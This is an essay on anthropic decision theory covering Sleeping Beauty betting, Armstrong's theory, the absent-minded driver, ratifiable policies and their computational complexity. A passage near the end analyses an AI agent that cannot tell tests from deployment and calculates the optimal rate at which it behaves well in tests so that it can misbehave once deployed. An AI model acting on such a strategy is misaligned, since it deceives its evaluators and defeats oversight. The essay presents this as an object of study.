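In the coupon game, Beauty kept her winnings from both days and wanted the total to be as large as possible. If each instance instead spent her winnings the same day, the two tails instances would still run the same algorithm on the same input, but each would want the money for herself. Armstrong compares such instances to two nationalists from different countries who both believe "my country right or wrong". They agree on that sentence, but disagree once each replaces "my country" with the country's name.

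*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) describes two functionally identical clones that each want the same scarce resource. This conflict cannot arise under what the survey calls reward mirroring, where both agents calculate identical rewards from shared objective information. *Where do selfish values come from?* lists several ways to design a selfish agent, including making its utility depend on its own perceptions and writing a detailed description of the agent into a fixed utility function when it is created. Each copy of the first kind of agent pursues utility based on its own perceptions, while copies of the second kind all work for whoever fits the description.

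Knowing that the instances are identical is not enough to tell whose gains each one pursues. Armstrong finds it far from obvious that the Monday instance would give up a chocolate so that the Tuesday instance could have three.

### Deciding without self-locating beliefs

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory starts from the ordinary probability of the coin toss, Sleeping Beauty's utility function, the fact that the instances are identical, and the standard expected utility calculation. To these he adds three principles, starting with the one he considers most intuitive.

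Consistency over time means that an agent can commit herself to a future decision, unless her future self will forget the commitment or have different preferences. She might put money in escrow, make a public promise, or simply decide to be a consistent person. Beauty can commit her Monday and Tuesday selves on Sunday, but on Monday she cannot commit her Tuesday self, who will not remember the commitment.

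Under the principle of irrelevant outside details, how a problem came about should not affect the decision. If two problems have identical agents who face identical choices, with the same probabilities and the same consequences for their utilities, the agents should decide alike in both. For example, Beauty might wake without any memory of her life before Monday, and someone might offer to sell those memories back to her just long enough for her to decide about the coupon. Armstrong thinks she should not pay, since nothing in the memories would affect her choice.

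Identical instances with the same information follow the same policy, so their decisions are linked. Differences in how agents' decisions come to match are called irrelevant inside details. Suppose two situations have the same set-up and the same possible linked decisions, and each linked decision gives every agent the same utility in both. If the agents know this, they should make the same decision in both situations.

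### Causes, totals and averages

The coupon costs £x at every awakening and pays £1 if the coin lands tails. An agent who spends every pound on an impersonal cause doesn't care which instance earns the money. On Sunday, she values the policy of buying at £(1 − 3x/2), as before, so she commits her later selves to buying whenever x is below 2/3.

In a variant called the incubator, nobody exists on Sunday. A machine tosses a coin and creates one person on heads or two on tails, in identical rooms. No earlier self exists to make a commitment, but the case matches one in which an earlier Beauty existed and the machine copied her. The price is still 2/3, by the principle of outside details.

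An agent who adds up the welfare of all instances also pays 2/3, because on tails two of them each gain 1 − x. She has to care equally about every instance, but not about anyone else. If she cares about everyone, she should also care about the seller's losses, so Armstrong has an unconscious machine sell the coupons.

Averaging gives a different price. On tails, each instance gains 1 − x, and so does the average instance. The policy of buying is therefore worth

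½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x

and she pays at most 1/2.

That price depends on whom she includes in the average. If she also cares about N other people, whom the bet does not affect, the average gain on tails is 2(1 − x)/(2 + N) and the average loss on heads is x/(1 + N). These are equal when

x = 2(1 + N)/(4 + 3N)

The price is 50p with nobody else, about 57p with one other person, 65p with ten and 66.4p with a hundred, and it approaches two-thirds of a pound as the number of other people grows. In a large population, one extra instance hardly changes the number she divides by, so averaging ranks her options almost the same way as adding does. Armstrong compares this to a long-standing complaint about SSA, that its probabilities depend on which observers one includes in the "reference class".

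He explains the Doomsday argument in the same way. That argument uses SSA to infer, from how few humans have lived so far, that humanity will probably die out soon. Suppose there will be 1,000 people if humanity survives and 100 if it does not, with each outcome equally likely. An averaging agent can choose between a coupon that pays £1 if humanity survives and one that pays £1 if an unrelated fair coin lands heads. The survival coupon is worth ½ × 1/1,000 = 0.0005 to her. The coin coupon is worth ½ × (½ × 1/1,000 + ½ × 1/100) = 0.00275, over five times as much, although both are equally likely to pay. She chooses the coin coupon only because a pound raises the average more when there are fewer people, even though she seems to be betting on extinction.

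### Two kinds of selfishness

Consistency over time cannot determine what a selfish agent should pay, because selfish instances differ in their preferences. Armstrong calls the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Both exist if the coin lands tails, but only one exists if it lands heads, and it is equally likely to be either.

If Beauty identifies herself by physical continuity, she cares only about the person with her body, and a world that contains only Snow White doesn't matter to her. If she uses psychological continuity, Snow White counts as her in that world, since the two have the same mind. On tails, she cares only about her own gains under either definition. The psychological definition is a little odd, because Snow White counts as Beauty only when Beauty is not there.

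The table shows Beauty's utility when everyone who exists buys the coupon.

| What Beauty values | Heads, only Beauty (1/4) | Heads, only Snow White (1/4) | Tails, both (1/2) | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | 2/3 |
| Average welfare | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |
| Herself, by physical continuity | −x | 0 | 1 − x | 2/3 |
| Herself, by psychological continuity | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |

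With physical continuity, the expected utility is

¼ × (−x) + ¼ × 0 + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − ¾x

which is zero at x = 2/3. With psychological continuity it is

¼ × (−x) + ¼ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x

which is zero at x = 1/2. Armstrong reaches the same prices through the principle of inside details. The psychological row is identical to the averaging row, so those two agents must decide alike. The physical row has exactly half the expected utility of the total row, and halving a utility function changes no decisions.

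Beauty's chance of existing is 3/4. Dividing ½ − ¾x by that chance gives 2/3 − x, the value a CDT thirder calculates on waking, while a CDT halfer calculates ½ − x. The old disagreement about the coin's probability has become a disagreement about whether Beauty cares about a loss to Snow White in a world where Beauty doesn't exist. Ordinary cases don't help us choose between the two definitions, because they agree whenever there is only one candidate for being Beauty.

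The table fits the incubator better than the original story, in which heads always leads to the Monday awakening. A Monday instance who cared only about herself would value the coupon at ½ − x. A Tuesday instance never exists on heads, so she would value it at ½(1 − x), which is positive at any price below £1. Neither instance knows which one she is. Giving the two valuations equal weight gives 2/3 again, but that weighting is an extra assumption that looks a lot like a self-locating belief.

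An earlier version of Armstrong's paper had selfish agents pay only 1/2. Beluga's *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* disputed this with a story about gnomes. Before the coin toss, a gnome is already in each of the incubator's two rooms, and neither knows which room it is in. If a person appears in its room, the gnome adopts that person's goals and advises them. Each gnome faces four equally likely cases. A person appears in its room in three of them, and two of those three are tails. Ordinary updating therefore gives the gnome a credence of 2/3 in tails, so it advises a selfish person to pay up to 2/3.

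The same gnome seems to give altruists bad advice. For someone who adds up welfare, it counts both purchases on tails, as an EDT thirder does, and recommends paying up to 4/5 instead of 2/3. A commenter on Beluga's post traced the discrepancy to the empty room. A gnome that finds nobody in its room adopts no goals and doesn't care what the person next door loses, but an altruist would care. The price of 4/5 is correct for an altruist who counts everyone's welfare only in worlds where she herself exists:

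¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 5x/4

The EDT thirder does well by this altruist's standard. The commenter also defined a jealous agent, who subtracts the other person's winnings from her own and ignores worlds without her. The two gains cancel on tails, and she can only lose on heads, so she should pay nothing.

The gnome argument does not refute the price of 1/2. If a gnome knew in advance that the people would be selfish by psychological continuity, and fully adopted that outlook, it would also count the loss in the next room when its own room was empty. It would then advise paying no more than 1/2. Armstrong's later version includes both kinds of selfishness. He concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents who can change their definition of it will have reason to do so.

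Armstrong still overlooks the difference between psychological selfishness and selfishness by physical continuity when he discusses a well-known objection to thirding. In Nick Bostrom's example, physics leaves open whether the universe has a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, and a "presumptuous philosopher" declares that thirding makes the larger universe almost certain. Suppose the smaller universe contains one such philosopher and the larger one a trillion trillion. Armstrong says that a philosopher who adds up everyone's welfare should bet on the larger universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one, because that many philosophers will win the bet if he is right. He says a selfish philosopher should bet at even odds, which removes the paradox. According to the table, however, even odds are right only for a psychologically selfish philosopher. One who is selfish by physical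 continuity would accept the same odds as the altruist.

### Linked decisions

A causal theorist can object that the principle of inside details assumes too much. It resembles evidential decision theory (EDT), because each agent considers only outcomes in which both decide alike, although neither decision causes the other. Armstrong replies that any agent, including a causal one, would want other agents and her own future copies to behave this way. Only selfish agents need the principle, so he suggests thinking of it as a deal they would all like everyone to follow.

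This dispute matters little for the ordinary coupon. A selfish instance gains or loses only by her own purchase, so she can ignore what the other does. But suppose each coupon pays its £1 to the other instance, if there is one. On heads, the buyer pays x and nobody receives anything. On tails, if both buy, each pays x and receives £1 from the other's coupon. The payoffs are the same as before, so the principle requires the same price of 1/2 or 2/3. A selfish CDT instance would pay nothing, because her own coupon never pays her. This is the twin dilemma again, and the idea of a deal doesn't resolve it, because a causal agent may want everyone to keep the deal and still think she would do better by breaking it.

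Armstrong then extends the theory to agents who are not identical. He defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if the agents make it true whenever both believe it. In the prisoner's dilemma, two identical agents who believe they will choose alike both cooperate, which makes their belief true. If they believe they will choose differently, each expects to gain by defecting, so both defect and their belief is false.

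An agent who follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any other agent who would do the same. This is an assumption about how their decisions are related that is true if both agents make it. The agent then maximises expected utility given that linking, using the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds. Causal decision theory also has a self-confirming linking, which is that the other agent will choose as if the two decisions were independent.

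In Armstrong's example, both agents serve the same impersonal cause, but each has an independent 50% chance of valuing a coupon at 5p more than its face value, perhaps because she likes the colour. If they believe they will decide alike, both will buy at any price below 2/3 of a pound, and both will refuse at any price more than 5p above that. The belief is therefore self-confirming in both ranges.

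Between those ranges, assuming that both agents will decide alike can lead them to decide differently. Suppose the coupon costs 68p and both agents make this assumption. An agent who doesn't care about the colour values buying at 1 − 1.5 × 0.68 = −£0.02 and refuses. Liking the colour adds 5p, which makes the value positive, so an agent who likes it buys. Half the time, only one of the two likes the colour, and they decide differently. If they drop the assumption and each considers a single purchase at even odds, the coupon is worth at most 55p even to an agent who likes the colour, so both refuse and thus decide alike.

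Agents who differ may also have several self-confirming linkings available and disagree about which is best, since each may divide the gains differently. Armstrong sets this bargaining problem aside and says the theory is incomplete without an agreed way to divide gains. He claims only that agents who follow the theory can secure certain gains, not that it is the ideal decision theory.

### Credences and caring

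If Beauty's price depends on whom she cares about, her bets may reveal her concerns rather than her beliefs. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that bets always do this when several observers in one world have identical experiences. Suppose a machine makes five copies of a sleeping woman, destroys the original, and randomly assigns the copies the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. For a year it feeds each comatose copy in proportion to her number, so they end up with very different masses. Each copy then wakes and, before she can notice her size, bets on which number she was assigned.

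To win as much as possible in total, the five copies should all bet on 1, because two of them will be right. If they instead care more about the heavier copies and weight each copy's winnings by her number, a bet on 10 wins for 10/18 of the total weight and a bet on 1 wins for 2/18, so they should all bet on 10. They then behave as if each thought she was probably the heaviest. A copy who cares only about herself cannot act on that preference, because all five reason alike and she cannot choose a bet that favours her over the others.

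In general, if c(i) is the weight that the copies give to the winnings of copy i, they should bet as if their credence in being copy i were

c(i) / Σ c(j)

Adlam therefore compares these credences to a "caring measure". Once the five copies have chosen their weights, they have nothing left to find out, whereas a gambler who has decided to maximise her winnings on a biased coin still needs to find out how often it lands heads. The argument concerns only how to divide credence within a world, and Adlam allows that there may be a right way to divide it between worlds. She leaves the Sleeping Beauty problem, which involves both, out of the main argument, but thinks her view favours double halfing.

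In *Anthropics*, Armstrong (2021) describes the different theories of anthropic probability as answers to different questions. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that an agent's goals should not affect her credences. Beauty's credence that the coin landed tails is a belief about the world, so it should not change when she becomes less selfish or starts to doubt EDT. The essay also notes that the case for pairing EDT with halfing assumes that she cares about payoffs to other instances as much as her own. Someone who chose a credence because it led to good bets would have to reconsider it whenever she came to care more or less about other instances.

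That is a good objection to using bets to settle what Beauty should believe. It is weaker against anthropic decision theory, which assigns her no credence about which instance she is, so there is none to adjust. But the theory gives no answer if Beauty has nothing to buy and only wants to know how confident she should be that the coin landed tails.

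## Payoffs that depend on several instances together

An instance in an additive game can work out what its own choice adds without knowing what the other instances do, but in the two rooms with the green and red buttons, the better button depends on which one the other instance presses. Both instances want the same payoff, so they have no conflict over whose gains count, but they have to coordinate without communicating. Game theorists have studied this difficulty mostly through the absent-minded driver problem.

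### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home along a motorway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another.

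He therefore cannot plan to drive past the first exit and take the second. If he cannot randomise, he can only exit at every junction, for a payoff of 0, or continue at every junction, for a payoff of 1. He plans to continue, but when he reaches a junction, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. He now wants to exit, although he always knew he would reach a junction and his preferences have not changed. If he then reflects that he would also have exited at the first junction, he concludes that he must be there now and should continue after all.

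Randomising helps him but does not remove the conflict. Suppose he continues with probability p at each junction, with a fresh random draw each time. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so his expected utility is

U(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

Tossing a coin at each junction is worth 1.25. The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

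Under this plan he reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. Thirding therefore gives him a credence of 1 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 3/5 that he is at the first. Suppose he now considers a new probability, q, of continuing at this junction and at any later one. From the first junction, the rest of the trip is worth 4q − 3q². From the second, it is worth q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q. His expected utility is

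3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q)

Keeping to the plan gives 1.6, but q = 1/3 gives 1.8, so he wants to exit twice as often as he had planned.

Piccione and Rubinstein saw the paradox as a conflict between two principles of rationality. The first is that the driver should keep to an optimal plan unless he receives new information or his preferences change. The second is that he should maximise expected utility at every moment, given his current beliefs.

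### What the driver can change

The calculation with q assumes that the driver can change his behaviour at this junction and later ones, but not at an earlier one. He could instead hold his behaviour at the other junction fixed, as in CDT, or treat his present choice as settling what he does at both, as in EDT.

Suppose he changes only what he does at the present junction, and expects to continue with probability 2/3 if he meets another. Exiting is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 from the first junction and 1 from the second, so overall it is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. Since the two are equal, he gains nothing by departing from the plan.

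This result depends on thirding. Halfing divides the probability of each complete trip equally among its junctions, which gives the driver a credence of 2/3 that he is at the first junction. Exiting is then worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so a CDT halfer would abandon the best plan.

If the driver treats his choice as settling both junctions, halfing leads him to the best policy. He reaches at least one junction on every trip, so arriving at one doesn't change the probabilities of the complete trips. At the junction, a policy of continuing with probability q is therefore worth 4q − 3q², as it was in the bar, and 2/3 is still best. An EDT thirder counts trips with two junctions twice, so he maximises 2(4q − 3q²)/(1 + q) and continues with a probability of about 0.53.

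The remaining possibility is that his decision changes what he does at the present junction and any later one. If his standing policy is to continue with probability p, the best new probability is 2/3 − p/2. This equals p when p = 4/9, so he has no reason to change a policy of exiting with probability 5/9. Judged from the bar, that policy has an expected payoff of only 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than he could get by tossing a coin at each junction.

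| What he takes himself to change | Belief | Settled probability of continuing | Value in the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| This junction only | Thirding | 2/3 | 1.333 |
| This junction only | Halfing | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| Both junctions | Halfing | 2/3 | 1.333 |
| Both junctions | Thirding | 0.528 | 1.275 |
| This junction and later ones | Thirding | 4/9 | 1.185 |

As with the coupon, CDT works with thirding and EDT works with halfing for the driver. His case is harder, because his policy affects how many junctions he reaches as well as what he gains at each. Piccione and Rubinstein observe that in Leonard Savage's standard theory of choice, a state of the world does not depend on the agent's act. But the driver reaches the second junction only by continuing at the first, so "being at the second junction" depends on what he does.

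The dispute over the twin dilemma recurs here, with the driver's later self as the twin. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), denied that there was a paradox. In their view, a driver at one junction can determine only what he does there. He knows that the same reasoning applies at the other junction, but he can coordinate the two only at the planning stage. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), replied that these assumptions were plausible but not compulsory. Their critics had said that only a "mysterious psychic process" could give the driver control of a later junction. Piccione and Rubinstein asked what mysterious process would convince him that changing his action now was no evidence of what he would do later in identical circumstances.

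Other proposed solutions also recommend exiting with probability 1/3. Itzhak Gilboa replaced the driver with two independent agents, each equally likely to reach the first junction and each taking the other's behaviour as given. The best plan is this game's only equilibrium in which both agents behave alike. But in another equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always continues. The average payoff is then 2, more than any plan can achieve in the original problem, so the two problems are not equivalent. Joseph Halpern had the driver reconsider only the first time he reaches a junction. Piccione and Rubinstein wondered why a driver who decides to keep his plan should rule out being at the second junction.

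They also described a case in which a change really would last. A computer program chooses the driver's action at each junction and asks him to type Y or N. Typing Y carries out the choice. Typing N replaces the program with one that continues with a different probability at this junction and any later one, without asking again. If the program continues with probability 2/3 and its replacement with probability 1/3, a thirder who expects to type Y on other occasions prefers N, which has an expected payoff of 1.8 against 1.6 for Y. A program that exits with probability 5/9 is the only one for which Y is the better answer whatever the replacement.

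But typing N also gives the driver something he lacked in the original problem. A program that he replaces at the first junction is still there at the second, so it acts as a kind of memory. If he types N a quarter of the time he is asked, his trip is worth

¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅔ × (¼ × 3 + ¾ × 2) = 1.375

which is more than any policy can earn without the keyboard. His wish to type N is therefore reasonable, but it comes from the new option and is no reason to abandon the plan of exiting with probability 1/3 in the original problem. (Typing N every time would reduce the value of the trip to 1.)

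### Small changes of policy

The driver's two calculations agree for a reason that applies to many other problems. At any value of p, a CDT thirder at a junction gains

(4 − 6p)/(1 + p)

by continuing instead of exiting. The numerator is the derivative of 4p − 3p², which is the rate at which the value of the plan rises with p. The denominator is the expected number of junctions he reaches.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proved a general version of this in 2022, which *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* restates. Let I be an information set, F(I) the expected number of times the player reaches it, and p(a) the probability with which her policy chooses action a there. Then

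∂U/∂p(a) = F(I) × EU(a)

where EU(a) is the expected utility, for a CDT thirder, of choosing a this once and following the policy at all other times.

To see why, suppose the probability of choosing a rises by a small amount ε for every instance with the same information. The chance that two instances both act differently as a result is of order ε², which is negligible when ε is small enough. The change in U is therefore almost entirely the sum of what each instance would achieve if it alone acted differently, with each situation weighted by the probability of reaching it. A thirder's credences are these weights divided by F(I), as in additive games.

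A policy is ratifiable if no instance wants to deviate from it while the others follow it. For a CDT thirder, this is true exactly when no small shift of probability from one action to another raises ex ante utility to first order. Such a policy is a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point in optimisation theory. An ex ante optimal policy is always ratifiable for a CDT thirder, since no shift improves it. Piccione and Rubinstein proved this part of the result in 1997, and Cooper and colleagues later extended it to predictors.

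In the two rooms, pressing green with probability p is worth 20p − 16p². The derivative, 20 − 32p, is zero at the ex ante optimum, p = 5/8. If the other instance presses green with that probability, green and red are both worth $6.25, so a CDT instance has no reason to deviate from the best policy. It prefers red only when it expects the other to press green with probability greater than 5/8.

The theorem assumes that the player's uncertainty is symmetrical. If the driver thinks at the second junction that he might be at the first, he must also think at the first that he might be at the second. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* drops this assumption and constructs a case in which the best plan is no longer optimal at the moment of action.

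Thirding also changes what the trip seems to be worth. Halpern and Adam Grove pointed out that a driver who would accept 4/3 in the bar to give up the trip will refuse it at a junction, where he values the rest of the trip at 1.6. This change of valuation is sometimes helpful. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry describe a passenger who cannot tell two intersections apart. Half of all trips end at A after the first intersection, and the rest go on to a second and end at B or C with equal probability. At each intersection she can pay $30 for a ticket that wins $100 if she ends up at C. Before she leaves, one ticket is worth only $25. But buying at every intersection earns

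½ × (−30) + ¼ × (−60) + ¼ × 140 = $5

on average. A thirder at an intersection has a credence of 1/3 in C, values the ticket at about $33 and correctly buys it.

Suppose someone offers the driver 1.5 at every junction to abandon the trip. Always accepting is worth 1.5, and always refusing is worth 4/3. Yet if he expects to refuse on other occasions, he compares 1.5 with the 1.6 he expects from refusing now, and refuses again. Always refusing is therefore ratifiable, even though it is worth less than always accepting.

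### Three Awakenings

Conitzer devised a simpler example, in which no coin is tossed and nobody disputes the credences. Beauty wakes on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, with no memory of the other days, and presses Left or Right each time. Her payment depends on how often she presses Right:

| Presses of Right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | $200 | $300 | $0 | $100 |

Suppose she is sure that she presses the same button on both of the other days. If that button is Left, pressing Right today raises her payment from $200 to $300. If it is Right, pressing Right today raises her payment from nothing to $100. Either way she gains $100, so a CDT agent presses Right. She reasons the same way each day and receives $100, although pressing Left every day would have earned her $200.

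If she can randomise and presses Right with probability p each day, her expected payment is

200(1 − p)³ + 900p(1 − p)² + 100p³

The derivative of this expression is 300 − 2,400p + 2,400p², which is zero at p ≈ 0.146 and at p ≈ 0.854. The first is the best policy, worth about $220.70, and the second is the worst, worth about $79.30. Both are ratifiable because small changes in p have no first-order effect at either point. Always pressing Right is also ratifiable, since the derivative at p = 1 is positive and p cannot go any higher. Always pressing Left is not ratifiable, even though it earns twice as much as always pressing Right.

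Ratifiability thus permits the best policy but doesn't require it. The policy a CDT agent ends up with depends on what she initially expects herself to do. Suppose she gradually adjusts her policy towards whichever button looks better. If she starts out expecting to press Left, she will stop at 0.146. If she starts close to always pressing Right, she will stay there.

An EDT agent treats all three presses as one choice and compares whole policies, so she presses Left if she cannot randomise and chooses a probability of 0.146 if she can. Conitzer grants that the example may give evidential theorists some support, but he is not willing to give up CDT over it.

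He adds a biased coin to support his warning that profit is an unreliable sign of true belief. The coin has a 99% chance of landing heads, in which case Beauty plays Three Awakenings. If it lands tails, she wakes three times and earns $100 for each press of Left. Since she wakes three times in either case, thirders and halfers agree that her credence in heads should be 99%. A CDT agent with that credence always presses Right and earns $99 on average. If her credence in heads were instead 1%, she would always press Left and earn $201 on average.

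Conitzer was responding to James Shaw's argument against thirding. In Shaw's Waking Game (2013), Beauty wakes on one day if a fair coin lands heads and on four days if it lands tails. Each time she wakes, she presses one of two buttons, Left or Right. On heads, she receives $400 for pressing Left or $200 for pressing Right. On tails, she receives $100 if she always presses Left and $200 if she always presses Right. If she presses Left on some of the four days and Right on others, she receives $200 if she pressed Left on Monday and $100 if she pressed Right.

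Shaw assumes that Beauty cannot randomise and is convinced that people always press the same button at every awakening. A thirder gives heads a credence of 1/5. If her other presses are Left, she values Left at $160 and Right at $180. If they are Right, the values are $180 and $200. Right is worth more to her in both cases, so a CDT thirder always presses Right and earns $200, although always pressing Left would earn $250 on average. A CDT halfer gives heads a credence of 1/2 and presses Left.

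The halfer's advantage depends on the ban on randomising. If Beauty presses Right with probability p, her expected payment is

300 − 150p − 50(1 − p)⁴ + 50p⁴

The best value of p is about 0.09, which earns about $252.20. Both this policy and always pressing Right are ratifiable for a CDT thirder. A CDT halfer presses Left whatever she expects of her other selves, so she can never earn more than $250. Shaw's game exposes a weakness in combining CDT with thirding, but Three Awakenings shows the same weakness without any disagreement about credences. The problem comes from trying to coordinate several instances by considering one at a time. Cooper and colleagues likewise note that a version of CDT based on ratifiability works badly when agents cannot randomise.

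An EDT halfer avoids these failures, because all of Beauty's awakenings belong to one information set and she ranks policies there as she would have on Sunday. An EDT thirder still goes wrong in Shaw's game, where she values always pressing Left at $160 and always pressing Right at $200. When a problem has several information sets, even an EDT halfer can get stuck on a suboptimal policy. Battigalli's *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (1997) gives an example in which a player can stop at once for 3 or continue. If she continues, she sees a random move to the left or the right, and can then either leave with 2 or go on, forget which way the move went, and guess. A correct guess pays 5 after left and 6 after right, and a wrong one pays nothing.

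Her best plan is to go on only after right and then guess right, which is worth (2 + 6)/2 = 4. Going on only after left and then guessing left is worth (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5. Yet no change at a single information set improves the second plan. For example, if she went on after right, her later self would still guess left. Battigalli thinks it is reasonable to hold the later guess fixed, because a player who sees no sign of a deviation will assume she has followed her plan.

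Every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable for an EDT halfer, and every policy ratifiable for an EDT halfer is also ratifiable for a CDT thirder. EDT with halfing is therefore the stricter test, but a policy can pass it without being ex ante optimal.

### Why instances may need to randomise

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* gives a practical example. A company installs a content recommendation program on many people's phones. It wants to learn which content people like, but the phones can't communicate with it during the day. If the program is deterministic and has the same information on every phone, it shows everyone the same thing and the company learns very little. If each phone chooses at random, the company can compare how people respond to different content. With two kinds of content and ten phones, independent coin tosses would select the same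 kind for all ten only about 0.2% of the time.

A single decision maker with perfect memory never needs to randomise. John Isbell showed in 1957 that this is also true of a forgetful one, as long as no course of events takes her through the same information set twice. Her expected utility is then linear in the probabilities she assigns at any one information set, so she can maximise it by choosing some action for certain. When several instances in one course of events share an information set, her expected utility depends on products of those probabilities. It can then be highest at a probability between 0 and 1, as the driver's is at 2/3.

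Randomising only partly makes up for the missing information. A driver who could count junctions would always get home and receive 4, three times the value of the forgetful driver's best plan. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) study the largest such ratio that any non-negative payoffs could produce for a given pattern of forgetting. They prove that computing it is among the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ, a class computer scientists believe to be harder than NP, even when nobody meets the same information set twice.

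### Finding a good policy

Ex ante utility is a polynomial in a policy's probabilities, and finding a polynomial's maximum can be very difficult. The 2023 complexity paper shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy reaches a given expected utility. No known method solves such problems efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists. The result holds even if the player has a single information set and the game tree is only three levels deep.

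Finding a policy that is ratifiable for a CDT thirder is easier. The paper places this task in CLS, a class of problems that can be solved by repeatedly making small improvements until no small step helps, though this may take very many steps. The general result requires a computable lower bound on how often the player visits any information set she can reach. But deciding whether some ratifiable policy earns at least a given amount is again NP-hard.

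Tewolde and colleagues added in 2024 that finding a policy ratifiable under EDT with halfing is PLS-complete, where PLS is a related complexity class based on improvement in discrete steps. Efficient algorithms can find rough approximations of both kinds of ratifiable policy. The results for EDT assume a fixed limit on the number of actions at each information set. Approximating the ex ante optimum can remain NP-hard even at a fixed level of precision.

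Ratifiable policies also exist in games between several forgetful players. Such games sometimes have no Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing her entire strategy while the others keep theirs. Lambert, Marple and Shoham's *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (2018) extkends Piccione and Rubinstein's method of changing one decision at a time to games with many players. It proves that every finite game has at least one equilibrium in which no player can gain from such a change.

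*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well algorithms find such policies in practice, using 61 generated problems of three types. In the first, a tester runs an AI agent in simulations that it cannot tell from reality, and deploys it only if it behaves as intended. In the second, an agent searches a network for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, and has to forget everyone it finds unsuitable. The third type consists of random decision trees. The largest problems had more than 20 million nodes.

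Gurobi, a commercial solver, searches for the global optimum. The other algorithms search for policies that are ratifiable for a CDT thirder. Despite its name, gradient descent here moves the policy a small step in the direction that raises utility fastest, and AMSGrad is a version that adapts its step size. For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current policy, and it chooses actions with probability proportional to their positive totals. The variant RM+ resets negative totals to zero.

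| Algorithm | Converged | Matched the best value found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Most runs had a limit of four hours. Gurobi failed to finish on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 nodes and on other problems with more than about 20,000. On a simulation problem with four million nodes, gradient descent took 45 minutes and RM+ took seven minutes, and both found a policy worth 14.01. The comparison gave the gradient methods an advantage, because Tewolde and colleagues tried several settings for each and reported the fastest. Regret matching has no settings to tune.

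In the paper's detailed results, whenever Gurobi finished and so established the optimum, the other algorithms had found a policy of the same value, but these were mostly small problems. On a random tree with 42,000 nodes, Gurobi ran out of time with a policy worth 0.69, while regret matching reached 0.65 and gradient descent 0.55. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which both gradient descent and regret matching settle on a policy arbitrarily far below the best.

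A small simulation problem shows how an algorithm can get stuck. Suppose an agent faces two tests and then deployment, and cannot tell them apart. If it misbehaves in a test, it receives 0 and the process ends. In deployment, it receives 1 for behaving as intended and 10 for misbehaving. If it behaves as intended with probability p each time, its expected payoff is

p²(p + 10(1 − p)) = 10p² − 9p³

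This is highest at p = 20/27, so an agent that would rather misbehave still does best by behaving as intended about 74% of the time, for a payoff of about 1.83. But always misbehaving, which has a payoff of zero, is also ratifiable, because an instance that behaves well in the first test gains nothing if the next instance fails the second. The derivative at p = 0 is zero, so gradient descent that starts there stays there.

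## Instances inside a predictor

The agent in the last example could not tell a test from deployment, which gave it a reason to behave well. The same uncertainty can arise in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor runs a copy of the agent's decision procedure, an agent facing the two boxes might be that copy. If it is, its choice causes the prediction in the ordinary sense. This possibility gives even a causal decision theorist a reason to take one box.

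### The simulation argument

Several people arrived at this argument independently. The statistician Radford Neal published it in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). He mentions there that the journal *Mind* had rejected his paper on the idea twenty years earlier. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed it in a blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005). Cooper and colleagues also credit Jessica Taylor (2016). A mathematics student who had not found the argument elsewhere posted it on LessWrong as *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*.

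Suppose the predictor runs one accurate simulation, and nothing in either instance's experience reveals which one it is. Every possible world contains two instances, so halfers and thirders both have a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box puts $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. If she is the real person, taking one box costs her $1,000. Assume for now that both instances want the real person to have the money. Under CDT, the advantage of taking one box is

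½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $499,500

She doesn't need to know what the other instance does, because her own choice makes the same difference either way. Taking one box is better whenever her credence that she is the simulation is above 1/1,001, so she doesn't need to think it likely.

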